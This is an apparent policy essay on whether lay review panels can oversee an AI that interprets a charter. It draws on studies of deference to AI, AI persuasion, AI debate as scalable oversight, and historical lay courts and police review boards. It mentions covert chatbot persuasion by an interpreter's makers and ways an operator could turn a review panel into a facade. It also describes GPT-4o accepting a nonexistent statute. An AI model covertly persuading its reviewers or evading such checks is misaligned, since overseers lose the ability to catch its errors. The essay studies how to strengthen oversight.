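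In *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes that citizens help write a constitution for AI, and that "AI courts" then develop case law on how its principles apply. These courts would at least decide what the constitution requires in particular cases, but Abiri wants their decisions mainly as examples for training models. Someone who lost a benefit through a machine ruling would therefore still need another body to review it. Neither company's project had the public review rulings either.

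## Lay reviewers facing a machine that knows more and argues better

Athenian jurors heard two rival politicians, and members of Ireland's assembly could question a range of experts. People who review an AI interpreter might hear only from the AI, which applies legal rules more consistently than federal judges do and can write a capable defence of any ruling it gives. If it rules that a video call counts as a hearing "in person", it can explain why in a page of clear prose, but it could have defended the opposite ruling just as well.

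Reviewers could fail in three ways. They may defer to the machine, approving a ruling because the machine is probably right and they would only be guessing. The machine's defence of its ruling may persuade them to accept a misreading of the law. Or they may reject a faithful ruling because a machine issued it. Researchers could tell these failures apart by changing what reviewers see. Deference would appear even if reviewers saw the ruling without its defence, persuasion would appear only after they had read the defence, and this kind of rejection would appear only if they knew a machine had written the ruling.

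### Deferring to the machine

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first answered alone, then questioned GPT-3.5, knowing it was usually but not always right, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. The AI's answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better by copying them.

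The overall score doesn't show how people did when the machine was wrong, which is when a check matters. Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the AI had answered wrongly beforehand, and 72 of them (38%) got it right. In 20 of those 72 cases, the AI gave the correct answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer by probing it in several ways. When the AI's original answer was right, participants answered correctly about 82% of the time.

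GPT-3.5 is a very old model, and a modern interpreter would make far fewer mistakes, which makes the reviewers' job harder. Suppose the interpreter is right in 980 of 1,000 rulings and reviewers do as well as Recchia's participants. They would catch seven or eight of the 20 mistakes but object to about 176 faithful rulings, so only about 4% of their objections would be justified. A reviewer who knows this has a good reason to defer, but a panel that always defers would catch none of the mistakes.

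People also find AI legal advice attractive when they don't know where it came from. For *Objection Overruled!* (2024), Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues showed 100 people in Britain legal advice written by lawyers and by GPT-4o. Participants rated how confident they would feel acting on it, from 1 to 9. Those who didn't know the source gave the AI's advice 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74, and a second experiment repeated the result. Those who knew the source gave 7.42 and 7.30, which was not a significant difference. Knowing the source seems to have raised confidence in the lawyers' advice without lowering confidence in the AI's.

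These ratings measure willingness to act, not whether the advice was correct. One question concerned a ticket that supposedly cited "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". The AI accepted the name and explained what the section prohibited. The lawyer presumed the ticket really concerned the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 and advised on that. Few lay readers could tell which had the right statute. A preference for AI advice may be more justified now, since law professors also preferred AI answers in Stanford's blind test, but unlike most lay readers, the professors could recognise a wrong statute.

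### Being persuaded by it

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on persuasion. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. Some of the humans were elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. These debaters had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research, and they could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. In a separate test, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

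The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words, against 54 for the debaters, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 such claims and only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

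Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading does little to protect a panel that votes the same afternoon.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared open and hidden persuasion. They built a chatbot for everyday use and recruited 3,160 American voters. For eight weeks, some participants used a version that quietly argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which was indistinguishable from zero. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

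The hidden arguments had so little effect partly because people seldom saw them. Even after Velez and colleagues added news stories and prompts about economics to the site, 40% of the people assigned to the covert chatbot never had a conversation in which it mentioned basic income. This makes it less worrying that an interpreter's makers could use an everyday chatbot to prepare the public for their reading of a clause. But members of a review panel would lack the protection these voters had, because they would be given the machine's case to read.

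A shift of 21 points would greatly change how often a panel rejects a misreading. Suppose 60% of the public would reject a certain misreading without hearing the machine's defence of it. A majority of an 11-member panel would then reject it about 75% of the time. If the defence cut that 60% to 39%, the panel would reject it only about 22% of the time. The real effect could be smaller, because reviewers can check an argument about a clause against its text, whereas there is no such text for a view on basic income. It could also be larger, because hardly anyone has a settled opinion on what "in person" means.

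### Rejecting a ruling because a machine made it

Distrust of machines could in principle offset deference, but it would turn reviewers against good and bad rulings alike. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies, most of them from before 2025, and found that people tend to support AI that extends human abilities and to be more sceptical where it seems to replace human judgment. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026) found a similar pattern for legal decisions in an experiment with 264 people. Participants rated a decision as less fair when they believed that an AI had made it alone, but rated a decision by a human and an AI together about as fair as a human's.

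Very little human involvement may be enough to make decisions aided by an algorithm seem as fair as human ones. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who had consulted an algorithm's recommendation. Letting a human make the final decision, "even when human scrutiny is minimal", closed the gap in perceived fairness among white and conservative participants and narrowed it among others.

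A lay panel that approved everything might make an AI interpreter's rulings seem nearly as fair as a judge's. The interpreter's makers would then have a motive to set up a panel but not to make it effective. Public satisfaction with a reviewed system is therefore not evidence that the review catches errors.

Some people object to AI judges on principle. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, describes litigants who don't care how persuasive an AI's opinions are because they think human dignity requires fellow humans to hear their claims. The blog also notes that an AI isn't friends with the other side's lawyer and doesn't need to win re-election, which is a reason to trust it more. The dignity objection is a serious reason to refuse to live with a machine's rulings, but it has no bearing on whether a particular ruling follows from the charter. A reviewer who holds it should be able to say so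 without calling the ruling a misreading.

### Two machines arguing before a lay judge

A panel may do better if a second machine attacks the first one's reasoning. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner, in the hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose.

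Early tests of debate had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in 2022, short debates failed to make judges more accurate on a reading test when the judges didn't have full access to the text. In 2023, debate worked better than a single adviser, even though only the debaters could see the text. By 2024, researchers using AI judges had found that debate gave no consistent advantage over answering directly when neither side had hidden information.

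Two newer experiments recorded people's views before they got any help, which gives a proper baseline. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used claims about COVID-19 and recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views and half sceptical of them. Carro and colleagues used little-known facts about science and technology. Each question had two possible answers, and the single adviser argued for the wrong one half the time.

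| Experiment | Help | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Two AI debaters | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One AI adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Two AI debaters | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Only the last eight points or so of the 16-point gain in Carro's debates suggest that judges found the truth. About half the judges held a false general belief about the topic, and the group started below the 50% that guessing would give. A judge who stopped believing something false and then guessed would also have improved. Rahman's gain of seven points is smaller but more convincing, because those judges were already doing better than chance.

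The results for single advisers are more worrying, because an interpreter that defends its own misreading to a panel is in the same position as those advisers. When Rahman's adviser argued for the wrong answer to people who had started with the right one, only 49% still had it at the end. After a debate, between 12% and 20% of people who started with the right answer ended up wrong, depending on their initial confidence, compared with 27% to 41% after a session with one adviser.

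An AI assistant that helps reviewers think has worked less well than an AI opponent. In Recchia's second study, people checked GPT-4's long answers by searching online, some with research guidance from GPT-4 itself. The guidance gave no overall advantage, and both groups became more confident even in wrong answers. Carro and colleagues had people discuss a debate with two AI models, one for each side. The participants' accuracy rose only from 54% to 57%, which could be chance.

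A weakness of debate is that judges may reward style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. The judges knew the story only from what the debaters told them. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to use padding, jargon, fallacies or an early claim meant to stick in the judge's mind. On average, these tricks moved verdicts 8.6 points toward the side that used them, whether it was right or wrong.

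Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, each story had a fixed speaking order, so this comparison is between two pairs of stories, and one pair may have been easier. Judges who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. This is a more useful clue, although those judges may just have been more careful. In a dispute about a charter, the closest thing to physical evidence is the charter's wording, but Liu's judges had no text to check the speeches against.

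### How far people agree about written rules

None of these experiments involved deciding what a charter requires. The closest evidence comes from people who check AI conversations against written rules. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, wrote detailed rulebooks for content moderation at the technology company Cisco, one of them over 300 lines long. Three people and three AI models then applied the same rulebooks. On nonviolent crime, the people failed to reach unanimity in 30.1% of conversations and the models in 8.4%, so two people agreed about 80% of the time on average, and two models about 94%. On harassment and hate speech, both groups were unanimous at least 95% of the time.

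Berlin and Swanda argue that nobody can keep such a long document in mind, so people fall back on intuition. Some flagged death threats without checking, as the rules required, whether the threat had an identifiable target. They were reacting to how bad the conversation looked, much as a reviewer might react to the fraudster.

People judge more consistently when the rules are narrow. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable AI behaviour, pairs of people judged whether a response committed one specific violation, and they agreed 88.9% of the time. Their kappa was 0.76, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

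Even AI evaluators disagree about how to apply OpenAI's Model Spec, which is much closer to a founding charter. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three AI evaluators judged whether answers complied with it. Any two agreed only 68% to 77% of the time, with a kappa of 0.42. In one case, a model had left evolution and climate change out of a home-school science curriculum it planned for a religious family. One evaluator found no violation because the plan contained no scientific falsehoods.

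Even high agreement can mean little when most answers comply. Two people who each approve 95% of answers at random will agree about 90% of the time, so reviewers can agree on nearly everything and still get a low kappa. Similarly, members of a panel reviewing a mostly faithful interpreter could agree on almost every ruling without showing that they can recognise a bad one.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used AI evaluators to test models against the Model Spec and other published rules. One of its cases would divide reviewers who follow a rule's wording from those who follow its purpose. The Model Spec said that in a dangerous situation the assistant should try to prevent harm, but should give a disclaimer and only generic advice. The evaluators therefore marked down models that explained how to perform CPR. Most lay reviewers would surely approve of the CPR instructions,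 but nobody could tell from their votes alone whether they had read the rule for its purpose or ignored it.

### What reviewers should read, and in what order

Reviewers should have the whole charter as well as the clause and the agreed facts, since someone who extracts a single clause may leave out another that changes its meaning. But Berlin and Swanda's results suggest that reviewers will not absorb hundreds of lines, so each side should point to the few passages it relies on.

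Lay reviewers should write down a first vote before they read the machine's defence, just as lay members of a mixed panel should before they hear the lawyer. The defence can still sway them. Rahman's judges all recorded an answer first, and half of those who were right still abandoned it when a lone adviser argued against them.

The defence should be short and in plain words, and it should tie each claim to a passage reviewers can look up. A limit near the length of a human debater's replies would remove the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues traced to volume. It would also leave reviewers time to check the claims, which matters because people are poor at sensing which ones are false.

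The machine's ruling should come with an opposing brief of the same length, and half the reviewers should read the brief first in case the order matters. A human advocate might be outmatched, so another AI model should at least help write the brief, preferably one from a different company that is less likely to share the machine's mistakes. In both Rahman's and Carro's experiments, the two debaters were the same model and therefore equally skilled, and a weaker opponent might protect reviewers no better than having no opponent.

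Reviewers can then vote again, separately. Carro and colleagues found that majority voting after a debate raised groups' accuracy from 43% to 63%, and that discussion afterwards did not raise it further. If the panel has read both briefs, the second vote should count, because people were more accurate after a debate than they had been alone. If nobody has filed an opposing brief, the first vote should count, because hearing only one side made people no more accurate and led many to abandon the right answer.

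## People's assessors in Soviet and Chinese courts

Opposing briefs and written first votes help a panel only if the people who run it want it to find mistakes. Soviet lay members could outvote the professional judge in almost every trial but rarely did.

### The Soviet design

The Bolsheviks abolished the Russian jury in 1917 and replaced it with a mixed tribunal. *The Court System* (Supreme Soviet of the USSR, 1938), a statute that covered all Soviet courts, gave most trials one professional judge and two lay members called people's assessors. The assessors had "all the rights of judges" while they sat. They voted on law as well as fact, so the two could outvote the judge. Thaman (2007), in *The Nullification of the Russian Jury*, calls this the most influential model of a mixed tribunal and names Eastern Europe, China and Vietnam among the places that followed it.

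Other parts of the statute help explain why assessors seldom used their power. Communist Party organizations, trade unions and meetings at factories, farms and military units nominated the candidates. An assessor normally served no more than ten days a year, alongside a full-time judge who scheduled the cases and ran the hearings. Three professional judges decided any appeal.

Reforms in 1958 extended assessors' service to two weeks and moved their elections into workplaces. Avrah (1960), in *Участие народных заседателей в осуществлении правосудия по уголовным делам*, a dissertation on assessors in criminal cases, saw no need for a secret ballot once a workforce had discussed the candidates. Avrah also proposed letting the workforce dismiss an assessor by open vote for undermining the court's authority. Under that rule, assessors who argued with a judge would have had to rely on their colleagues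 and managers for support.

Zarovneva (1981), in *Проблемы повышения социальной активности народных заседателей*, surveyed 480 assessors in the Soviet Far East, where she had served as an assessor, to find out how to make them more active. Only 7% had looked at the case file a few days before the hearing. Another 30% first saw it on the day of the hearing, 47% first saw it during the hearing, and 10% never saw it. Of those who looked at the file, 9% read all of it.

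Zarovneva also asked about disagreements. Of 120 assessors who had disagreed with the judge, 38% pretended to agree because they thought the judge knew better, as status characteristics theory predicts. Another 30% changed their position for fear of being isolated. She suspected that people nominated for their obedience at work were unlikely to argue in court, and suggested seating up to six assessors in the most serious cases. Avrah had opposed larger panels, arguing that the existing ones mostly reached lawful verdicts.

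Critics called the Soviet assessors "nodders". The judges were not independent either. Russians spoke of "telephone law", meaning instructions to judges from Party or other officials. Thaman cites a 1988 survey in which 60 of 120 judges said that within the past year an official had suggested how to decide a particular case.

Acquittals were almost unknown, though the assessors weren't the only reason. A judge with too little evidence would send the case back to the investigators, who could quietly drop it. But courts in Vitebsk convicted twelve innocent people of crimes committed by a man who killed 33 women, and the state executed at least one of the twelve. If those trials used the usual panel, assessors held two of the three votes.

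### What observers saw in Poland

A nickname is poor evidence of how often assessors agreed with the judge. Poland used the same three-member panel, and researchers there observed deliberations directly. *Lay Judges in the Polish Criminal Courts* (Pomorski, 1975) describes a study from the 1960s in which trainee judges, working as court clerks, recorded what happened in 257 cases. The panels didn't know they were being studied.

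The professional judge dominated about 60% of the deliberations, and in a fifth of cases ignored the lay members. The other 40% of deliberations were genuine discussions. Lay members clearly influenced the result in almost 40% of cases and formally outvoted the judge in 16 cases, or about 6%. Lay and professional judges in Sweden disagree less often than that. Polish lawyers badly underestimated the lay members' influence, and 46% of the professional judges surveyed thought they had none.

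About three-quarters of the lay members' influence favored the defendant, and most of it concerned the sentence. In one case, the lay members wanted a suspended sentence. The judge objected that her superiors would criticize her for being too lenient again, but she finally agreed. Lay members also resisted the official policy of punishing theft of public property more severely than theft from individuals, but they favored harsher sentences than the judges did for robbery and other violent crimes.

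This influence was real, but it mostly concerned which punishments were acceptable. The closest thing to a test of lay members' fidelity to the law comes from cases in which an outvoted judge filed a dissent. Appeal courts, which had no lay members, upheld the lay majority in 42% of them. But several different sentences can be lawful in the same case, so even this figure is weak evidence of how well lay members read the law.

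### A district court in Shaanxi

In *Double Whammy* (2016), Xin He found that assessors had far less influence in China. The study drew on a month at a district court in Shaanxi province in 2012, interviews with 11 assessors and eight judges, and phone calls to judges in 11 other parts of the country to check whether the court was typical.

In 2011, assessors sat in 713 of the court's 775 ordinary-procedure cases, or 92%. But 19 of the 42 assessors on the list were marked as busy, pregnant or sick, while one person sat in 139 cases. Some judges asked for particular assessors they found pleasant and efficient to work with. One assessor who insisted that judges explain their decisions said that only two did so, and that the court called her less often because of her insistence.

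The assessors couldn't see the file before a trial, and usually nobody deliberated with them afterwards. Instead, a clerk wrote minutes of a deliberation, often with the word "agreed" beside the assessors' names, and asked them to sign. Sometimes they signed after the judge had announced the decision. One clerk said that signing earlier would be inconvenient, because senior officials might still change the result.

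Only three challenges to a judge came up in the interviews. In one, two assessors outvoted the judge in a dispute over the right to buy a subsidized apartment, but the judgment still followed the judge's view. The judge may have been right, since one of the assessors was a friend of the defendant and the plaintiff had cited a law against such sales. In another case, an assessor found that the minutes contained an opinion he had never given. He said so, but signed anyway to spare the young judge embarrassment.

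Assessors did sometimes help. One who had sat in more than 250 cases remembered two in which a judge had taken his advice. In the first, he used common sense to question how much a thief had stolen. In the second, a taxi driver had hit a beggar and fled, then turned herself in and paid for his treatment before he died. The assessor argued for a suspended sentence, partly because she had a baby and her husband was leaving her. The judge agreed and sent the assessor to persuade the prosecutor. Xin He thinks the advice succeeded because jailing the mother would have caused trouble for the judge.

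Older assessors were also good at settling family disputes. One court in Guangdong seated four assessors with a single judge when it expected a litigant to protest. It did this in fewer than ten of its more than 10,000 cases a year. In such cases, assessors informed the court or made its decisions easier to accept, but they couldn't restrain a judge who was free to ignore them.

### Ignorance of the law and control of the judges

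Xin He attributes the assessors' weakness to two causes. The first is the professional judge's advantage in legal knowledge and control of the hearing, an advantage also seen in the German courts. The second is the regime's control over the judges. Chinese judges could suffer for decisions their superiors considered wrong, and assessors did not share that risk, so judges had good reason to decide cases themselves.

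Both causes were present in a lease dispute. A township government had ended the lease because it preferred another tenant, and the township head had spoken to the president of the court. Two assessors who knew nothing of this conversation insisted that the government had broken the contract. The judge thought they understood neither contract law nor the politics. She may have been right about the law, since the lease was longer than the law allowed and the tenant owed several months' rent. But their ignorance of the politics also left the assessors free to judge the contract on its terms.

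Poland does not fit this explanation well, because its lay judges had considerable influence under an authoritarian government. This may be because Polish professional judges could avoid blame for lay members' decisions. They could tell superiors that the lay members had outvoted them, and a quarter of Polish judges thought lay participation made the courts more independent. Chinese judges remained responsible whatever the assessors thought. Political control may therefore weaken lay members most when the professional judge is held responsible for their dissent.

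Russia later removed the first cause without fully removing the second. It brought back juries in nine regions in 1993 and 1994, and they deliberated without a judge. The International Reporting Project's *Rundown Jury* reports that the acquittal rate rose from half a percent in Soviet times to about 20% in 1997. The later figure probably covers only jury trials, mostly for murder, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. Thaman found that Russia's Supreme Court overturned most of the jury acquittals it heard on appeal.

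China's People's Assessors Law of 2018 is meant mainly to keep courts from handpicking assessors. It requires courts to choose most assessors at random and to limit how many cases each one hears in a year. Some of the most serious cases now go to panels of three judges and four assessors, where the assessors vote on the facts but can only give an opinion on the law. On smaller panels, they still vote on both.

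Assessors on the larger panels have no vote on the law, so they could do little to check whether rulings follow a charter. One of Xin He's concerns about the trial measures that preceded the statute was how to decide whether a question was factual or legal. If the judges decide, they can also limit what the assessors vote on.

### Signs that a check is a facade

Outsiders could look for five warning signs in a panel that reviews an AI interpreter. The company or agency that runs the interpreter could produce all five without threatening anyone.

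| Sign | Example from the courts | How an operator could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no dissent | Xin He's interviews turned up three challenges | Send reviewers mostly easy rulings and make approval the default |
| No power to choose cases | Polish court presidents assigned lay judges to cases | Decide which rulings the panel sees |
| No independent information | Chinese assessors had no access to the file | Show reviewers only the interpreter's own summary |
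| No protection for dissenters | Chinese assessors feared that the court would stop calling them | Stop inviting reviewers who often object |
| Publicity about participation in place of results | Avrah reported that Russia elected 330,000 assessors in 1957 | Publish the number of reviewers but not the rulings they changed |

An operator could produce some of these signs by accident. The Shaanxi court needed people who would turn up, so its administrator stopped calling those who were often unavailable, and the assessors who served most often were also the most cooperative. Scheduling software that favored quick reviewers could have the same effect, because someone who looks for mistakes takes longer than someone who approves everything. Pay could add to the problem. Most of the Shaanxi assessors Xin He interviewed came mainly for the fee of 35 yuan per case, which they earned whether or not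 they objected to anything.

Soviet officials had to telephone a judge to influence a ruling. The operator of an AI interpreter could quietly reword its instructions instead.

None of these signs is conclusive by itself. German assessors seldom disagree with the judge and normally don't see the file, while Polish lay judges could not choose their cases and still changed many sentences. Even a perfect panel would seldom object to an interpreter that was almost always right. An outside auditor could run a clearer test by secretly adding 50 rulings known to be unfaithful to the panel's cases. A panel that objected to only one or two of them would not be a useful check.

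The auditor should also check what happens after an objection. The two assessors in the apartment dispute used their lay majority as intended, but the judgment still went against them. The same would happen to a panel if the operator recorded its objections as feedback and left the rulings in force.

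## Civilian review boards over the police

Most American police chiefs can openly set aside a civilian review board's conclusions. The Chinese court in the apartment dispute also set aside the conclusions of the lay people involved. Review boards are still the best-documented case of lay people checking whether a skilled body follows written rules. New York's board handles thousands of complaints a year and publishes how often the police act on its findings.

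### Who investigates and who decides

Some boards have their own staff to interview witnesses and collect evidence. Others only review the file after the police have investigated themselves. Auditors, also called monitors, mostly study patterns across many cases. The New Orleans Office of the Independent Police Monitor's *Monthly Community Report* (2026), for example, announces a yearly study of use of force, complaints and discipline in the city's police department. Auditors are often lawyers or other specialists, so their work reveals less about lay judgment.

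| Type | Who gathers the evidence | Usual access to records | Who decides on discipline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigative board | Its own civilian staff | Police records, often with power to subpoena (legally compel) testimony and documents | Usually the police chief |
| Review board | The police | The finished police file, often without subpoena power | The police chief |
| Auditor or monitor | Mostly the police | Records from many cases, sometimes with subpoena power | The police chief |

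In practice, oversight bodies often mix these roles. In Davis, California, the auditor can also review individual investigations, though the police chief or deputy chief makes the final finding.

New York's Civilian Complaint Review Board is the largest in the country. It has subpoena power, more than 200 civilian employees and 15 part-time members. The board must include exactly three members who have worked in law enforcement.

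### A car search in New York

The Civilian Complaint Review Board's *Annual Report 2025* describes a complaint from a man who was driving a friend's car when an officer stopped him over its tinted windows. The officer searched the car for weapons, found none, then arrested the man and seized the car.

People can complain to the board directly or through the police, who pass the complaint on. In this case, the investigators had body-camera footage. The officer explained that the driver and his passenger had moved toward the back seat, that the passenger had previously been suspected of having a weapon, and that the driver was hostile.

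At the end of an investigation, staff write a report recommending a finding on each allegation, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit on the Timeliness of Civilian Complaint Review Board's Investigations*. Board members then vote, usually in panels of three. They substantiate an allegation if it is more likely than not that the officer did what the complaint alleges and that it was improper. In this case, the board found that the officer had no legal grounds for the search. It also found the seizure improper because the car was legally parked and was not evidence, and the officer had not tried to identify its owner.

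The board chooses a penalty from the police department's own guidelines, which assign a number of days to each type of misconduct. If the search and the seizure were worth three days each, for example, the total of six would mean a penalty of up to ten lost vacation days. A total of 11 or more leads to formal charges, which the board's lawyers usually prosecute before a judge who works for the police department. In 2025 the board substantiated allegations against 1,757 officers and departed from the guidelines in only nine cases.

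The police commissioner makes the final decision, even after a trial, and can reject both the finding and the penalty, but has to explain any lighter penalty in writing. Commissioner Jessica Tisch overruled a department judge who had recommended firing a lieutenant for shooting an unarmed man during a traffic stop, according to Gothamist's *Comptroller finds NYPD force complaints way up under Mayor Adams*.

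### Rules that someone else has interpreted

The US Constitution forbids "unreasonable" searches, a word as vague as any an AI interpreter would have to apply. The board didn't have to interpret it, because courts had already decided when an officer may search a car without a warrant, and the police department had its own written rules. The board only had to decide whether a few movements and a hostile driver were enough to justify the search. Chapman would give juries much the same task, with a judge telling them what the constitution means.

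A panel reviewing rulings on a new charter would have no such case law except the AI interpreter's own rulings. If the panel relied on those, it would be checking whether the interpreter was consistent with itself. It could approve every ruling on video hearings without asking whether the charter allows such hearings.

Within these limits, the board does sometimes separate what the rules allow from what people find acceptable. It uses the finding "within NYPD guidelines" for conduct that took place but was not shown by the evidence to be improper. In one case, officers stopped a man and his girlfriend on a moped. Neither wore a helmet, and the license plate came from a local store. The man complained about the stop, but the board found it lawful. This is a faithful decision that the complainant disliked, like a ruling in the fraudster's favor that leaves the agency unhappy. However, it is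 weak evidence that the reviewers can set sympathy aside, since they may have had none for the man.

It is also unclear how much of the judgment is the members' own. In 2025 they overturned only 486 of the staff's 10,279 recommendations, or about 5%, according to the Police Benevolent Association, the union for most of the city's officers. The staff may have been right in the other cases, but part-time members may also defer to full-time investigators, much as lay assessors defer to judges.

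### How often the police follow the board

The Civilian Complaint Review Board received 5,621 complaints in 2025, the second-highest number in a decade. It closed nearly 2,000 after a full investigation and substantiated at least one allegation in just over 960 of those, or about 48%, according to its year-end figures (Civilian Complaint Review Board, 2025). It did not fully investigate many other complaints because the complainants withdrew them, the board couldn't reach the complainants, or it lacked the staff.

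The police department's response to the board's recommendations changed dramatically in a single year:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 5,665 | 5,621 |
| Commissioner imposed at least the recommended discipline | 30% | 84% |
| The same, for cases without formal charges | 26% | 86% |

The change came from the police department rather than from better work by the board. Officers in New York generally can't face discipline more than 18 months after an incident. In 2024 the department dismissed 890 cases because it considered that deadline too close, including some the board had finished more than 60 days ahead. Police Commissioner Jessica Tisch ended the practice in the second quarter of 2025.

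The board was partly to blame for the delays. The New York City Comptroller (2025) found that more than half of its full investigations were prolonged. Gothamist's *NYPD misconduct complaints surge but many cases dismissed, watchdog report finds* reports that they took 408 days on average in 2024, which leaves less than five months for the rest of the process. The problem could easily return. Of the 1,757 officers with substantiated allegations in 2025, 1,109 were in cases that the board closed within 60 days of the deadline. A less cooperative commissioner could dismiss nearly two-thirds of the board's cases by reviving the old policy.

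The board also fell behind from July to October 2025, when it received 7% more complaints than a year earlier but closed 27% fewer cases, according to the City of New York.

The board's record is worst in the cases where its work is closest to enforcing a constitution. A court-ordered review in 2024 concluded that officers who made unconstitutional stops "rarely, if ever" faced discipline, even when the board had substantiated the complaint. David Jones cites this finding in *Mayor Takes Troubling Turn on Police Oversight, Reform* and criticizes Mayor Zohran Mamdani for retreating from the idea of giving the board the final say over discipline. The commissioner's authority rests on state law as well as the city's charter, so a mayor alone could not transfer it to the board.

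Mamdani has made smaller changes. In July 2026 the board got its first permanent chair since 2020. In October the mayor ordered a review of the department's rules on force and announced enough money to triple the staff of its inspector general, who studies patterns as an auditor does. BKReader's *Mayor Mamdani Directs Comprehensive Review of NYPD Use of Force* reports that the city also wants to finish disciplinary cases before officers can retire, as one did after killing 19-year-old Win Rozario in 2024. Also in October, Tisch let a disciplinary case go ahead ten years after the 2016 shooting it concerned, according to CBS News' *NYPD officer faces disciplinary trial in 2016 fatal shooting of Delrawn Small* (2026).

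### Dependence on police records

Better evidence has probably improved the board's decisions more than any change in its members. In the ten years before body cameras were common, it closed 52% of cases because it couldn't establish the facts, and failed to identify 21% of the officers. Newsday reports that by 2024 these figures had fallen to 22% and 12%. Without audio, the board often can't tell who is right about an alleged insult. But the police hold the footage, and the board has to request it.

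Complaints of racial profiling depend even more on records. In one of the board's examples, officers pull over a driver in a turban for rolling through a stop sign but ignore most other drivers who do the same. The stop looks lawful until someone compares it with how officers treated the other drivers. A 2021 law confirmed that the board could investigate such complaints, but the police began supplying the necessary data only after an agreement in 2023. In 2025 the board substantiated bias allegations against 21 officers.

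### Comparing eight cities

*Citizen Complaints Against the Police* (Terrill and Ingram, 2015) compares eight American cities with different systems of oversight. It covers 5,563 allegations, drawn from two years in each city between 2004 and 2008. Investigators sustained, or found merit in, 10.9% of all allegations but only 1.9% of those about force.

| Who handled complaints | Cities | Allegations | Sustained |
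|---|---|---|---|
| Police internal affairs only | Fort Wayne, Columbus | 1,967 | 11.8% |
| Internal affairs or the officer's commanders | Colorado Springs | 813 | 10.0% |
| The same, with a citizen review board | St. Petersburg, Knoxville, Charlotte | 769 | 18.6% |
| The same, with an independent office receiving complaints | Portland | 1,285 | 2.2% |
| Internal affairs, with independent investigators for serious cases | Albuquerque | 729 | 16.5% |

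After controlling for the type of allegation, Terrill and Ingram found that citizen review raised the odds of a sustained allegation by 78% compared with internal affairs alone. That would raise a rate of 11% to about 18%. Albuquerque's rate did not differ significantly from that of internal affairs alone, partly because the city had relatively few complaints about force or rudeness, which are hard to sustain. Portland's rate was much lower, though many of its cases were still pending.

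The boards in the three cities with citizen review did no investigating and saw only final decisions or appeals. If they caused the higher rate, they probably did so by making police investigators more careful, since outsiders might read the file. The people who test and instruct an AI interpreter might feel the same pressure, though the AI itself wouldn't.

Independent investigators were no more likely than internal affairs to sustain an allegation. When officers' own commanders investigated, the odds were 39% lower than for internal affairs. Distance from the accused officer may therefore matter more than whether the investigator is a civilian.

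None of this shows that the findings were correct, since a board could reach a 100% rate by sustaining every complaint, regardless of merit. The result also depends on three cities, and St. Petersburg, at 29.4%, accounts for much of the difference in the raw figures. An earlier national survey, which Terrill and Ingram cite, found the opposite, with police departments sustaining 6% of force complaints where they had review boards and 11% where they did not.

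Both comparisons have a selection problem. Cities often create boards after a scandal, so a city with a board may have had a worse police department to begin with. People may also file more complaints, including weak ones, when they trust the body that receives them. But a city government that creates a board may also hire a reforming chief, and the board would then get credit for the chief's work. A better study would follow cities before and after their boards gained new powers, and compare them with similar cities whose boards did not. It would also need a measure of police conduct that doesn't depend on complaints, such as a blind review of randomly chosen camera footage.

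### The unions' objection

Police unions argue that civilians misjudge a job they have never done. The *Dunn Report on Cleveland Police Review Board Citizen Complaints* traces some of the resistance to a deep belief within policing that only police understand the work. In New York, the Police Benevolent Association calls many of the board's investigators unqualified and biased, and points to hostile posts some of them had published online about the police. It also accuses the board of "second-guessing over minor issues", since 85% of the allegations it closed in 2025 were not substantiated.

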